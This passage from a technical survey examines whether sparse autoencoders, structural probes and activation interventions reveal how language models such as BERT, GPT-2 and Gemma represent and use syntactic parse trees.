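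The test is part of a broader criticism of SAEs. The training loss is a sum over separate tokens, with no term linking the codes of different tokens. Lubana and colleagues show that this implicitly assumes the codes at different positions are statistically independent. But real activations are far from independent. In the two language models they examined, up to 80% of the variance in an activation lay in the space spanned by the activations of the previous 500 tokens.

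Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, divides each activation into two parts:

$$x_t \approx D z^{\text{pred}}_t + D z^{\text{new}}_t.$$

Both parts use the same dictionary *D*. A learned attention layer computes the predictable code *z*<sup>pred</sup> from earlier tokens, with the current token as the query. An ordinary SAE step then encodes the remainder as the novel code *z*<sup>new</sup>, the only one of the two codes that has to be sparse. On web text, the method explained 79% of the variance in Gemma 2 2B's activations, the same share as a BatchTopK SAE.

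In the garden-path experiment, Lubana and colleagues first analyzed individual sentences. They computed a code for each token and the cosine similarity between every pair of codes. Hierarchical clustering then repeatedly merged the most similar tokens or groups until they formed a binary tree over the sentence. The tree from the SAE codes fits the misleading reading, while the tree from the predictable codes fits the correct reading, with *man* as the verb.

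Lubana and colleagues generated 50 garden-path sentences with GPT-5 and made an unambiguous control for each, changing the subject in some and adding a comma in others. For example, the control for *The old man the boat* is *The sailors man the boat*. Each sentence has a subject phrase, a verb phrase and an object phrase, which in the garden-path example are *the old*, *man* and *the boat*. The researchers averaged the codes within each phrase and compared the averages by cosine similarity.

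They expected a code that reflects the ambiguity to meet two conditions. The similarity between verb and subject should be about the same in garden-path and control sentences, because the model has to keep all possible parses open until it reaches the object. The verb should also be much more similar to the object than to the subject. The similarities were almost the same in both kinds of sentence for the predictable codes, but varied strongly for the SAE codes and the novel codes.

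### What clustering can show about phrases

The comparison concerns constituency, because the verb and its object form a phrase that excludes the subject. In the dependency tree, *old* and *boat* are both one arc from *man*, so neither would be expected to be more similar to it. A tree built by clustering is a natural candidate for a constituency tree, since each merge forms a possible phrase. But cosine similarity reflects everything in the codes, including word meaning and word class, and these phrases need not consist of neighbouring words.

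The SAE codes' failure is weak evidence that they lack the parse. Lubana and colleagues found that clustering the SAE codes of a story grouped tokens largely by word identity. Latents for particular words can dominate the similarity between codes and hide a smaller syntactic component that a trained probe could still find. Raw activations have the same problem. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that distances between raw activations recovered dependency arcs much less accurately than probe distances did.

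The predictable codes' success is also hard to interpret. A left-to-right model has the same activations for the first three words of *The old man the boat* and *The old man left the boat*. Both the SAE code and the predictable code of a token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the similarity between *old* and *man* is also the same in both sentences. Clustering can divide both sentences correctly only if *man* is more similar to the words after it than to *old* in the first sentence, and less similar to them in the second. This pair would be a more demanding test than *The old man the boat* and *The sailors man the boat*, which have the same correct division. A code that ignored the parse and always separated the first two words from the rest would look just as consistent on that second pair.

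This is a concern because Lubana and colleagues designed the predictable code to carry slowly changing information, and in stories it forms blocks of neighbouring tokens that match the events. Such a code will tend to give similar results for two sentences that differ in one word, whatever it contains about syntax. One could check this by scoring the clusters against a treebank, using the F1 measure that Arps and colleagues used for phrases, and comparing them with clusters based on word position alone.

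The predictable code is dense, even if it does contain the correct parse. The sparse part of the method, the novel code, behaved like an ordinary SAE in this test. The attention layer also combines information from several tokens, which helps with relations between words, but it means the layer may compute some of the structure itself, as a flexible probe might. The experiment therefore supports looking for phrases in a dense, context-dependent component, but it doesn't settle whether an ordinary SAE code preserves them.

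### Latents for a word in a role

If an SAE learns relations at all, it may learn them as pairs of a role and a word, such as "*actor* as subject". Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested this on 29,645 sentences of the form *the actor will see the chef*, made from five verbs and 77 occupations that could each be subject or object. They used one vector per sentence, which was the sentence embedding for three embedding models and the last layer's activation at the full stop for three language models. Because a single vector can contain all three roles, this avoids the problem that an arc joins two tokens.

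The underlying hypothesis is that models store such sentences as tensor product representations. Each word has a filler vector *f* and each role has a role vector *r*. Multiplying the two gives a matrix for the pair, and the model's vector is a linear function of the sum of these matrices:

$$h \approx W\,\mathrm{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i r_i^\top\Big) + b,$$

where vec writes the matrix as one long vector. *Actor* as subject and *actor* as object get different matrices, but both contain the same filler vector. This is a systematic version of the echoes that Wattenberg and Viégas described.

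The 159 ground-truth concepts are the 77 subjects, 77 objects and 5 verbs. Zhang and McCoy trained ordinary TopK SAEs and supervised SAEs. The supervised SAEs have one latent for each concept and an extra loss that trains each latent to match its concept. They scored each latent by the probability that it is more active on a random sentence with its concept than on a random sentence without it, so chance is 50%. For the TopK SAEs, they assigned each latent the concept it matched best in the training data and then scored it on new sentences.

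| Model | TopK: *R*² | TopK: quality (%) | Supervised: *R*² | Supervised: quality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.980 | 72.52 | 0.968 | 99.99 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.989 | 92.63 | 0.987 | 97.26 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.979 | 80.84 | 0.965 | 99.40 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.971 | 94.11 | 0.998 | 99.78 |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.984 | 93.97 | 0.989 | 99.85 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.990 | 97.94 | 0.991 | 99.45 |

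*R*² is the share of variance that the SAE reconstructs. For all three embedding models, the TopK SAE reconstructs the vectors slightly better than the supervised SAE, but its latents match the concepts less well. The gap is largest for ModernBERT. So good reconstruction does not guarantee that an SAE has latents for roles, even when little else in the data varies.

A quality of 94% is also less impressive than it sounds, because each occupation is the subject of only about 39 of the 2,966 test sentences. For a subject latent of that quality, a sentence with the right subject ranks, on average, below about 175 sentences with a different subject. At a quality of 99.9%, it would rank below about 3.

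The size of the gap should be interpreted cautiously. The quality score averages over latents rather than concepts. A TopK SAE with 1,024 latents has far more latents than there are concepts, and the extra ones can lower the average even if every concept has a good latent. Zhang and McCoy also chose the TopK SAEs with the best quality on validation data for the language models, but balanced sparsity against reconstruction for the embedding models. This may partly explain why the language models score higher. The SAEs chosen for the language models had 64 or 128 active latents per sentence, although each sentence contains only three concepts.

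A further experiment indicates that the pairs have internal structure. When fitting the formula to the embedding models, Zhang and McCoy left out every sentence in which any of seven nouns was the subject or any of seven others was the object. The formula explained 95% of the variance on sentences with these unseen combinations of noun and role, and 97% on sentences with familiar ones. The model's vector for "*coach* as subject" is therefore predictable from other uses of *coach* and other subjects. A dictionary with one latent for each pair would not show this regularity in its list of latents, but the relations between the latents' directions might.

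The experiment can't show whether there is a latent for "subject" in general. Every sentence has exactly one subject, so such a latent would have the same value in every sentence, and the SAE's constant term could replace it. The subject is also always the second word, so the experiment can't distinguish role from position. Passive sentences such as *the chef will be seen by the actor* would separate the two.

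All the sentences have one verb and no embedded clause, and Zhang and McCoy leave syntax trees to future work. Deeper trees would need more roles, such as "subject of the clause that modifies the object". If each noun could be modified by a clause with two more nouns, three levels would have 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 noun roles, and pairing every role with each of the 77 occupations would take 1,078 latents instead of 154. With an ordinary-sized vocabulary, most of the deeper pairs would be too rare for an SAE to learn.

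### Latents that stay active over several tokens

Temporal SAEs, which Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced, keep the usual encoder and change the training loss. They reserve a fifth of the latents for high-level information and train these to reconstruct the activation on their own. The other latents then encode what is left. An additional loss compares the high-level code *z*<sub>*t*</sub> of a token with the code of the token before it:

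$$-\log \frac{\exp s(z_t, z_{t-1})}{\sum_j \exp s\big(z_t, z^{(j)}_{t-1}\big)}.$$

Here *s* is cosine similarity, and *j* runs over all the texts in the training batch. The loss is low when neighbouring tokens have similar codes and tokens from different texts do not. Without the second condition, the SAE could achieve a low loss by giving every token the same code.

Bhalla and colleagues expect the high-level latents to carry meaning and topic, and the rest to carry syntax, which they regard as local. To test this, they trained probes on the SAE codes to predict the subject area of an exam question, which question a token came from, and the token's part of speech. Some probes used all the latents and others only the best 1, 5, 10 or 20. Temporal SAEs did clearly better than other SAEs on the first two tasks and about as well on part of speech. This is one of the few experiments to compare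 single latents, small groups and whole codes on a grammatical property. But part of speech is a property of a word, and a probe can often predict it without information about the sentence's syntactic tree.

Bhalla and colleagues' assumption that syntax is local holds for some tree properties but not for others. In *I prefer the morning flight through Denver*, tree depth changes at five of the six steps from one word to the next, so a loss that rewards constant codes would discourage the high-level latents from including one for depth. But in the ideal arc code, the latent for the arc above a phrase is active on every word of the phrase. The latent for a long embedded clause could stay active for dozens of words, longer than many topics last.

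The new loss is still unlikely to produce such latents, because it also rewards codes that distinguish one text from another. Nearly every text has subjects, objects and embedded clauses, but only some are about genetics, so topic latents reduce the loss much more.

### Hierarchies of concepts

A *Tree SAE* sounds like a dictionary for parse trees, but its tree is a hierarchy of broader and narrower concepts. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, assign each latent either no parent or one parent from a more general layer of the dictionary. A child latent can be active only when its parent is active on the same token:

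$$f^*_{\text{child}}(x) = \begin{cases} f_{\text{child}}(x) & \text{if } f^*_{\text{parent}}(x) > 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For example, one parent is active on expressions of time, such as *today* and *morning*, and two of its children specialise in narrower cases.

Earlier methods looked for parent-child pairs after training by checking whether one latent was active whenever another was. Cao and colleagues show that this criterion can link unrelated concepts. It made a latent for words like *Republican* and *Democrat* a child of the latent for time, because the time latent was weakly active on the same words. It would also make a latent that is active on 20% of all tokens a parent of most others. Cao and colleagues therefore also train the latents of the upper layers to reconstruct the activation without the lower ones, which pushes parent and child directions to match on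 the child's concept. Matryoshka SAEs also reconstruct activations at several levels, but they do not assign parents.

Unlike a parse tree, the hierarchy in a Tree SAE is fixed after training and applies to all texts. *Morning* is an expression of time in every sentence, but its head and its depth in the parse tree vary. A parent feature and its child in a Tree SAE are active on the same token, whereas a head and its dependent are different tokens.

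Even so, the architecture would suit one kind of syntactic code. In the ideal code for *The old red car stopped*, the latent for the arc from *car* to *old* is active only where the latent for the arc from *stopped* to *car* is also active. Each arc's latent would be a child of the latent for the arc above it. To apply to many sentences, latents would have to stand for types of path, such as "adjective modifier within a subject". Because each latent has only one parent, "adjective modifier within an object" would need a separate latent. With 37 relations, there are 37³ = 50,653 possible paths of length three. Most would be rare or impossible, but a Tree SAE would still need many latents for the same relation. In addition, Cao and colleagues' example concepts are all about meaning.

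### A structural probe on the dictionary

None of these experiments directly compares the two accounts of syntax. Jing and colleagues, Lubana and colleagues, and Zhang and McCoy do not fit a structural or polar probe to an SAE's codes, reconstructions or errors. Bhalla and colleagues train syntactic probes, but these predict parts of speech, not tree distances. A direct comparison would require a model with a good structural probe, an SAE for the same layer and a treebank.

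The first step would be to test the whole code by training separate structural probes of the same rank on the original activations *x*, the reconstructions *x̂* and the errors *e* = *x* − *x̂*, and comparing their UUAS and distance correlations on new sentences. If the probe on *x̂* does about as well as the one on *x*, the SAE has preserved the tree. If it does much worse and the probe on *e* does well, the tree is in the part the SAE leaves out. A reconstruction from principal components with the same share of explained variance would be a useful baseline, since any loss of variance could lower accuracy somewhat.

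The original probe's matrix *B* gives a second measure without new training:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Be \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert B(x-\bar{x}) \rVert^2} \quad \text{compared with} \quad \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert e \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\bar{x} \rVert^2},$$

where *x̄* is the mean activation. The ratio on the right is the share of variance that the SAE fails to explain overall, and the ratio on the left is the same share within the probe's subspace. If an SAE misses 20% of the variance overall but 60% in the probe's subspace, its training has sacrificed syntax in favour of other information.

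A probe on the code *z* is less straightforward. Because *x̂* is a linear function of *z*, multiplying the matrix of any probe on *x̂* by the decoder gives an equivalent probe on *z*. The best possible probe on *z* is therefore at least as good as the best one on *x̂*, and it could even beat the probe on *x*, because the encoder is non-linear. But it has many more parameters. For Gemma 2 2B, with 2,304 dimensions, a probe of rank 64 has about 147,000 parameters on the activations and over a million on a code with 16,384 latents. The English Web Treebank has only about one word for every four parameters of the larger probe. Many latents would therefore be active just a few times in the training data, and the probe could memorise particular words.

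To find out whether the latents themselves are good axes for the tree, one would forbid the probe to mix them. It could only give each latent *l* a weight *w*<sub>*l*</sub> of zero or more:

$$d(i,j) = \sum_l w_l\,(z_{il} - z_{jl})^2.$$

In the ideal arc code, this distance is exact when all the weights are 1. The distance would fail, even though an ordinary probe succeeds, if an arbitrary rotation separates the dictionary from the arcs. Limisiewicz and Mareček saw such a failure when they scaled BERT's neurons without rotating them. An L1 penalty on the weights would then show whether the distance needs only a handful of latents, which would indicate a compact group, or thousands, which would point to dilution.

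One could repeat the comparison suggested for the molecular models for depth, fitting a weighted sum of the best 1, 5, 20 or 100 latents and comparing it with a single probe direction on *x*. Test sentences like those about the pilot would separate depth from sentence position.

A polar version would take the difference between the codes of a head and its dependent and test whether a few latents identify the relation. It would need the same controls for word order and part of speech as the polar probe.

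## Interventions and behavioural tests

A probe can recover a parse tree from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use the tree. The words and their order determine most of the tree, so an activation that preserves much of the sentence may preserve the tree as a by-product. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) explain in *What if This Modified That?* that a high probe score doesn't show that the probe and the model's later layers rely on the same features of the activation.

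To test whether a model uses the tree information, researchers have to change that information and see what happens to the output. A convincing intervention must meet three conditions. It must change the tree information, which researchers can check with another probe. It must leave the rest of the activation alone, because enough damage of any kind lowers accuracy. And the syntactic hypothesis must predict how the output will change. For example, in *The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling*, the missing word is *were* if *the boy and the dog* is one phrase and *was* if the sentence joins two clauses. An edit towards the first parse should therefore raise the probability of *were*.

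Many experiments instead use ablation, removing information and measuring how much accuracy drops. This tests only whether the model gets worse, so a drop means little unless removing something random causes a smaller one.

### Stack top, depth and distance in brackets

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, tested causal use in a Dyck language with 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10. Their transformers have two layers, one attention head per layer, and activations of 16 to 64 dimensions. The main measure, accuracy on closing brackets at least ten positions after their matching opening brackets, was 98.2% or higher.

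They compared depth and tree distance with the stack top, which is the most recent bracket still open. The next closing bracket must match its type. At a closing bracket, the second layer's attention head put about 98% or more of its weight on the stack top, compared with just over 1% if it had spread its attention evenly. Masking this attention link lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points on harder versions of the language, with up to 40 bracket types and a maximum depth of 18. Masking a random link lowered it by 1.4 points.

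Sharma and colleagues also used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. They replaced an opening bracket with one of the wrong type, then restored the activation at the closing position at each processing step in turn. Restoring it before the second layer's attention recovered nothing, and restoring it afterwards recovered everything. They point out that full recovery is guaranteed after this attention step because no later step draws on other positions. The failure before it shows that the model had not yet retrieved the bracket type.

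For depth and distance, they removed the probe's directions from the activations. The depth ablation had no effect on the harder versions. For distance, they compared the probe's subspace with random ones in a 64-dimensional model:

| Directions removed | Change in accuracy, probe's subspace | Change in accuracy, random subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | −0.197 |
| 8 | −0.015 | −0.485 |
| 16 | −0.316 | −0.625 |
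| 32 | −0.458 | −0.751 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that depth and distance are readable but not causally necessary, while attention to the stack top is causally necessary. The stack-top result is very strong, but the evidence that depth and distance are unnecessary is weaker.

Distance was barely readable in the first place, with a correlation of 0.35 between the probe's estimates and true distances on ordinary test strings. According to the method description, the probe fitted plain distances instead of squared ones, and plain distances cannot match a branching tree exactly. Removing the probe's subspace may therefore leave most of the distance information in place. Depth was easier to read, with a correlation of 0.67 in the base model and 71–89% of the variance explained in the harder versions.

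The accuracy measure also favours the stack top, because depth doesn't determine the type of a closing bracket. A model could use depth to predict whether a string may end and whether the next bracket has to be a closing one without any effect on this measure.

Where the directions are removed also matters. Sharma and colleagues fitted their probes to the output of the last block and appear to have removed the directions there, after all attention had taken place. When they instead removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys, the vectors from which the second layer computes its attention weights, attention to the stack top fell by 0.78 to 0.89. They infer that attention probably does use the readable geometry. However, they report no comparison with removing random directions in this test, and removing any 8 to 32 directions from such small vectors might do a lot of damage. The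 safest conclusion is that the final step from activation to output does not need these directions.

The stack-top result also suggests that a dictionary can miss an important part of the mechanism. Masking the decisive attention weight did much more harm than removing the stack-top direction from the activations, and an SAE trained on activations does not cover attention weights.

In a small follow-up, the same architecture learned template sentences in which a verb had to agree with a subject across up to three prepositional phrases. Masking the link from verb to subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. In the fourth, the first layer carried part of the information. Larger models probably have more such alternative pathways. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that when researchers disrupt the attention heads most closely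 associated with subjects and verbs, syntactic information stays available through other pathways.

### Why removing one direction is not enough

An ablation can test whether a model needs some information only if it removes that information. Jiang (*Refit the Probe*, 2026) checked this by training a new probe on the activations after the ablation. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case examined. For example, in the first layer of a transformer trained on brackets, probe accuracy was 1.000 before and after the ablation.

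A two-number example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model stores a yes/no property *y* twice, so that the activation is (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads only the first number. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, *y*). The old probe fails, but a new one can read *y* from the second number. The output gets worse if the later layers use the first number and doesn't change if they use the second. Either way, the experimenter hasn't tested whether the model needs *y*, because the second number still stores it.

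Jiang replaces the single ablation with iterative nullspace projection. This existing method removes a probe's direction, fits a new probe, removes its direction, and repeats until no linear probe does better than chance. For comparison, Jiang removes a random subspace of the same size. The models had four layers and 128 dimensions, and one of their tasks was to output the current bracket depth.

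Removing one direction reduced the models' accuracy on the depth task by close to a third, although depth was still fully readable. In the transformer, removing 32 directions eliminated 83% of the accuracy above chance, compared with 4% for random directions. Removing 100 directions eliminated 93%, but removing a random subspace of the same size eliminated 59%, because little of the activation was left.

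The contrast was sharper on two tasks without brackets. In one, the models had to track whether the number of ones in a string so far was odd or even, and in the other, the combined effect of a series of permutations. Removing a single direction reduced performance by at most 4.9%, which on its own would suggest that the models did not use the property. Iterative removal reduced performance by 78–98% in nine of ten combinations of task and model, while removing random subspaces reduced it by at most 4%.

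These results don't contradict those of Sharma and colleagues. Jiang trained models to output depth, so the models had to represent it somewhere, whereas the models Sharma and colleagues studied had to predict brackets. But Jiang's criticism does apply to Sharma and colleagues' depth ablation. They don't report refitting a probe after the ablation, so we don't know whether depth was still readable.

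A null result can be informative if the intervention succeeds in removing the property. In one of Jiang's training runs of Mamba, a model type that uses no attention, a new probe scored 51.4% after 23 directions were removed, where chance is 50%, and the model still solved the odd-or-even task. The model therefore did not need the property in linearly readable form at that layer to solve the task.

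Jiang also found that a probe can be most accurate at one layer while ablation does the most damage at another. In Pythia-160M, a small pretrained transformer that Jiang fine-tuned on bracket depth, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, but removing the probe's direction did the most damage at layer 7. Researchers who choose an SAE's layer by probe accuracy may therefore intervene at the wrong layer.

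The iterative method removes only what a linear probe can detect, and the directions it removes may also carry other information. In the pretrained models, only 4 of 16 runs reached chance before the method hit its limit of 256 directions.

### What this means for ablating a latent

Switching off latent *l* changes the activation from *x* to

$$x' = x - z_l d_l,$$

where *z*<sub>*l*</sub> is the latent's value and *d*<sub>*l*</sub> its dictionary direction. If other latents also carry tree depth, or if some depth information is in the part of *x* that the SAE fails to reconstruct, a new probe on *x*′ will still find it. An unchanged output then doesn't show that the model can do without depth. The experiments that clamped single latents in artificial grammars have this weakness. A changed output is ambiguous as well, because the latent may also carry information about position or word class.

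In Jiang's two-number example, a dictionary could do better than the probe. The two numbers always agree, so an SAE needs only one latent, pointing along the diagonal, to represent both, and switching it off removes both copies. Switching off one latent would not be enough if the dictionary spread depth over many, as the SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B did with years and temperature.

To test whether SAE latents are necessary for decoding syntactic depth, an experimenter could remove the latent most closely related to depth, refit the depth probe, and repeat with the next latent until the probe falls to chance. Removing random groups of equally active latents would provide a comparison. If the probe stays accurate with every latent removed, the depth information lies in the SAE's reconstruction error, and no test of the latents can distinguish a subspace from sparse features.

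### Editing a parse in BERT

Tucker and colleagues moved activations from one valid parse of an ambiguous sentence towards another, rather than removing syntax from them. They adjusted BERT-large's activations step by step to lower a trained probe's loss on the desired parse, then ran the remaining layers to predict the missing word. They used a depth probe, a linear distance probe, and distance probes with two and three layers.

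One test set had 243 sentences like the one about the boy and the dog. With the three-layer distance probe, edits towards the parse in which *the boy and the dog* is a phrase raised the probability of plural verbs at layers including 6 to 14. The other test set had 60 sentences such as *When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran*. An adverb fits if the vet ran, and a word like *she* fits if the dog scratched the vet. The edits moved these predictions in the expected direction too. Edits with the linear distance probe had a weaker effect, and edits with the depth probe had no consistent effect.

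Tucker and colleagues conclude that BERT uses a representation of syntax similar to tree distance. Their experiment comes closest to meeting the three conditions, since the two parses predict different words. The depth probe failed even though the parses differ in depth. In the usual dependency analysis, *boy* and *dog* are each one level deeper in the plural parse. But the distance between them falls from 3 to 1, so the distance probe requires a larger change.

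The experiment says less about a low-rank subspace. For a linear probe with matrix *B*, the gradient of a squared distance is

$$\nabla_{h_i} \lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2 = 2B^\top B(h_i-h_j),$$

which lies in the probe's subspace, so simple gradient steps would leave everything at right angles to it unchanged. Tucker and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which rescales each coordinate separately and can therefore move the activation out of the subspace. The three-layer probe, which worked best, has 1,024 units in its hidden layers, as many as the activation has dimensions. Nothing confines its edits to a small subspace.

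The same edits had no consistent effect on a BERT model fine-tuned to answer questions. One test asked *Who was desperate?* after *The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the politician*. The choice of layer affected the answers more than the choice of parse. Tucker and colleagues suggest that this model may not use the syntax the probes detect, but acknowledge they cannot prove it.

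Redundant copies of the syntactic information are another possible explanation. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) addresses them with dropout probes. Training hides a random part of the activation from the probe in each batch, which pushes the probe to use every copy. An edit based on such a probe should change all the copies, including any that the model uses.

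### Editing a partial parse in GPT-2

A left-to-right model has to predict the next word before the parse is complete. After *Even though the band left the party*, the party may be what the band left or the subject of a new clause, as in *the party went on*. *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues, 2022) therefore built probes that work like a parser that keeps a stack of partial trees. At each step, the parser links the top two trees, in either direction, or moves on to the next word.

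The geometric probe calculates the probability of each parsing step from the structural probe's distances and depths. Words that are close together are likely to be linked, with the shallower word as the head. A second probe passes the activations of the top two words on the stack through a small neural network, and a third has no explicit stack.

Eisape and colleagues edited GPT-2's activations towards one of the two parses and measured the probability of continuations that fit it. Edits made with the neural-network probe worked as predicted in both the smallest and the largest GPT-2. The effect was strongest at layer 2 of the small model, where continuations like *went on* became about eight times as likely. (The paper equates this with 3 nats, which would be a factor of about 20.) Training the probe with dropout improved the edits, which is consistent with GPT-2 storing the information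 redundantly.

Edits based on the geometric probe did not have the expected effects in GPT-2. This may not conflict with the result for BERT, because the geometric probe combines distances with depths, and depth edits had failed in BERT as well. BERT, unlike GPT-2, also represents each word using the whole sentence. Eisape and colleagues conclude that GPT-2's parsing may be based on a stack but not necessarily on geometry.

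The experiment by Eisape and colleagues included continuations that fit both parses or neither. The neural-network edits did not affect these as predicted, so the edits may have changed more than the parse. The researchers also describe the effects as small in absolute terms.

### Swapping the main verb

Chen and Chin found that their probe distances departed from Universal Dependencies in embedded clauses, and used activation patching to test why. They used pairs such as *What did she expect him to eat?* and *What did she think he ate?* In an early layer, they replaced the activation of *expect* with that of *think* without changing the words. If the main verb's activation carries information about the type of clause that follows, the probe distance from *what* to *him* should grow and the distance from *him* to *eat* should shrink. The reverse swap should have the opposite effects.

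All four changes went in the predicted direction in 8 of 13 models. In 11 models, at least one of the two swaps produced both predicted changes. Swaps between verbs that take the same type of clause produced changes in no consistent direction. The exceptions are hard to explain. In Qwen-3-4B, for example, the distance from subject to verb grew instead of shrinking, and Chen and Chin suggest that surface form or clause length may account for the original pattern in that model.

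Since the words stay the same, clause length, the word *to* and the visible verb form cannot explain the shift. The patch does not isolate a tree code, because it replaces the main verb's whole activation, including its meaning. The measured outcome is a probe distance, so the experiment shows what influences the geometry. Tucker and colleagues and Eisape and colleagues instead tested the geometry's effects. Chen and Chin leave open whether the models' behaviour depends on the geometry.

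### Do better probe scores go with better grammar?

If models use the trees that probes find, models with more readable trees might handle grammar better. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested this on 32 models, 21 of them decoders, with up to 8 billion parameters. They used three syntactic probes: a structural probe, a variant with a rotation and scalings like Limisiewicz and Mareček's, and a probe that picks each word's head from the sentence. A control probe predicted how similar two words of the same word class are in GloVe, an older set of word vectors that ignore context.

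The grammar test was BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs. A model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence than to the ungrammatical one. Agarwal and colleagues then fitted regressions across the models to predict BLiMP accuracy from probe accuracy on the grammatical sentences:

| Probe | Slope | *p*-value | Adjusted *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|
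| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Rotation and scalings | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

None of the three probes predicted overall accuracy. The only significant result across 13 grammatical phenomena was that two of the probes predicted accuracy on anaphor agreement, as in *herself* and *himself*. Agarwal and colleagues do not trust even this result, because the control probe significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, which are unrelated to its training task.

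Agarwal and colleagues also checked, for four difficult sets of pairs, whether the structural probe found the single arc that seemed most relevant, such as the one from subject to verb. In three of these sets, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong in only 40–60% of cases for most models. At least five models had significantly higher probe scores on sentences from correct pairs than on those from incorrect pairs in only 8 of the 67 sets. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that probing does not reliably reveal what a model knows about syntax.

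One possible reply is that 32 models are a small sample. The slope and *p*-value for the structural probe imply a 95% confidence interval for the slope from about −0.04 to 0.30. At the upper end, ten more points of UUAS would go with three more points on BLiMP. A sample of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the correlation is about 0.48 or higher. The data therefore rule out a strong relationship but not a modest one.

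The match rate for single arcs is also of limited use by itself. If the probe finds the arc in 90% of sentences and the model gets 50% of the pairs right, the match rate must lie between 40% and 60%, however closely the probe's successes are related to the model's. One would need to compare the match rate with the rate expected by chance for each model.

Probe errors could also hide a real relationship. In the sentences used by Diego-Simón and colleagues, the probe did worse when an intervening noun matched the subject in number, although such a noun helps models choose the right verb form. Probe accuracy can therefore fall while grammatical accuracy rises, even if the model uses syntax.

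Differences between models do not show what happens inside any one of them. Every model might use its encoding of syntactic trees, while differences in vocabulary or training data determine which one scores higher on BLiMP. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not intervene on the models. Their results are good evidence against using UUAS to rank models by grammatical ability, but do not show whether a given model uses the subspace its probe finds.

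### Subspaces and single directions

In Jiang's experiments, intervening on random directions that carried about as much variance as the probe's direction reduced accuracy by at most 0.4%. The much larger losses on the depth task were therefore specific to the probe's direction, which shows that the model is sensitive to that single direction. The best evidence for the stronger claim of necessity comes from removing dozens of directions.

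Removing a larger subspace also deletes everything else that lies in it. Switching off a group of SAE latents might be more precise, because it removes only what those latents contribute, whereas projecting out a subspace removes the activation's whole component along it. Whether this helps depends on how cleanly the SAE has separated depth from other properties.

A single direction is a poor target for interventions on tree distance, even in theory. In the ideal arc code, each word's activation contains the vectors of all the arcs above it. Turning *the party* from the object of *left* into the subject of *went* would require replacing arc vectors in the activations of both *the* and *party*, and a longer phrase would need the same change on every word. Editing one latent on one token would leave the words of a phrase in different parts of the tree.

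*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes coordinated edits of roughly this kind in GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It treats activations as combinations of items and structural positions, as Zhang and McCoy did, and edits them at every token and layer where this analysis predicts a change. Across 31 types of edit in arithmetic, logic, code and language, the output changed as predicted in 90% of cases on average. The figure was 98% for edits involving adjectives, 89% for prepositional phrases and 96% for relative clauses.

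These effects are much larger and more reliable than those in BERT and GPT-2. But editing so many activations comes close to giving the model a different sentence, so the edit's success doesn't show which directions are necessary. It supports the view that models use structural information spread over many tokens and layers, but gives little evidence that a single latent encodes a dependency arc.
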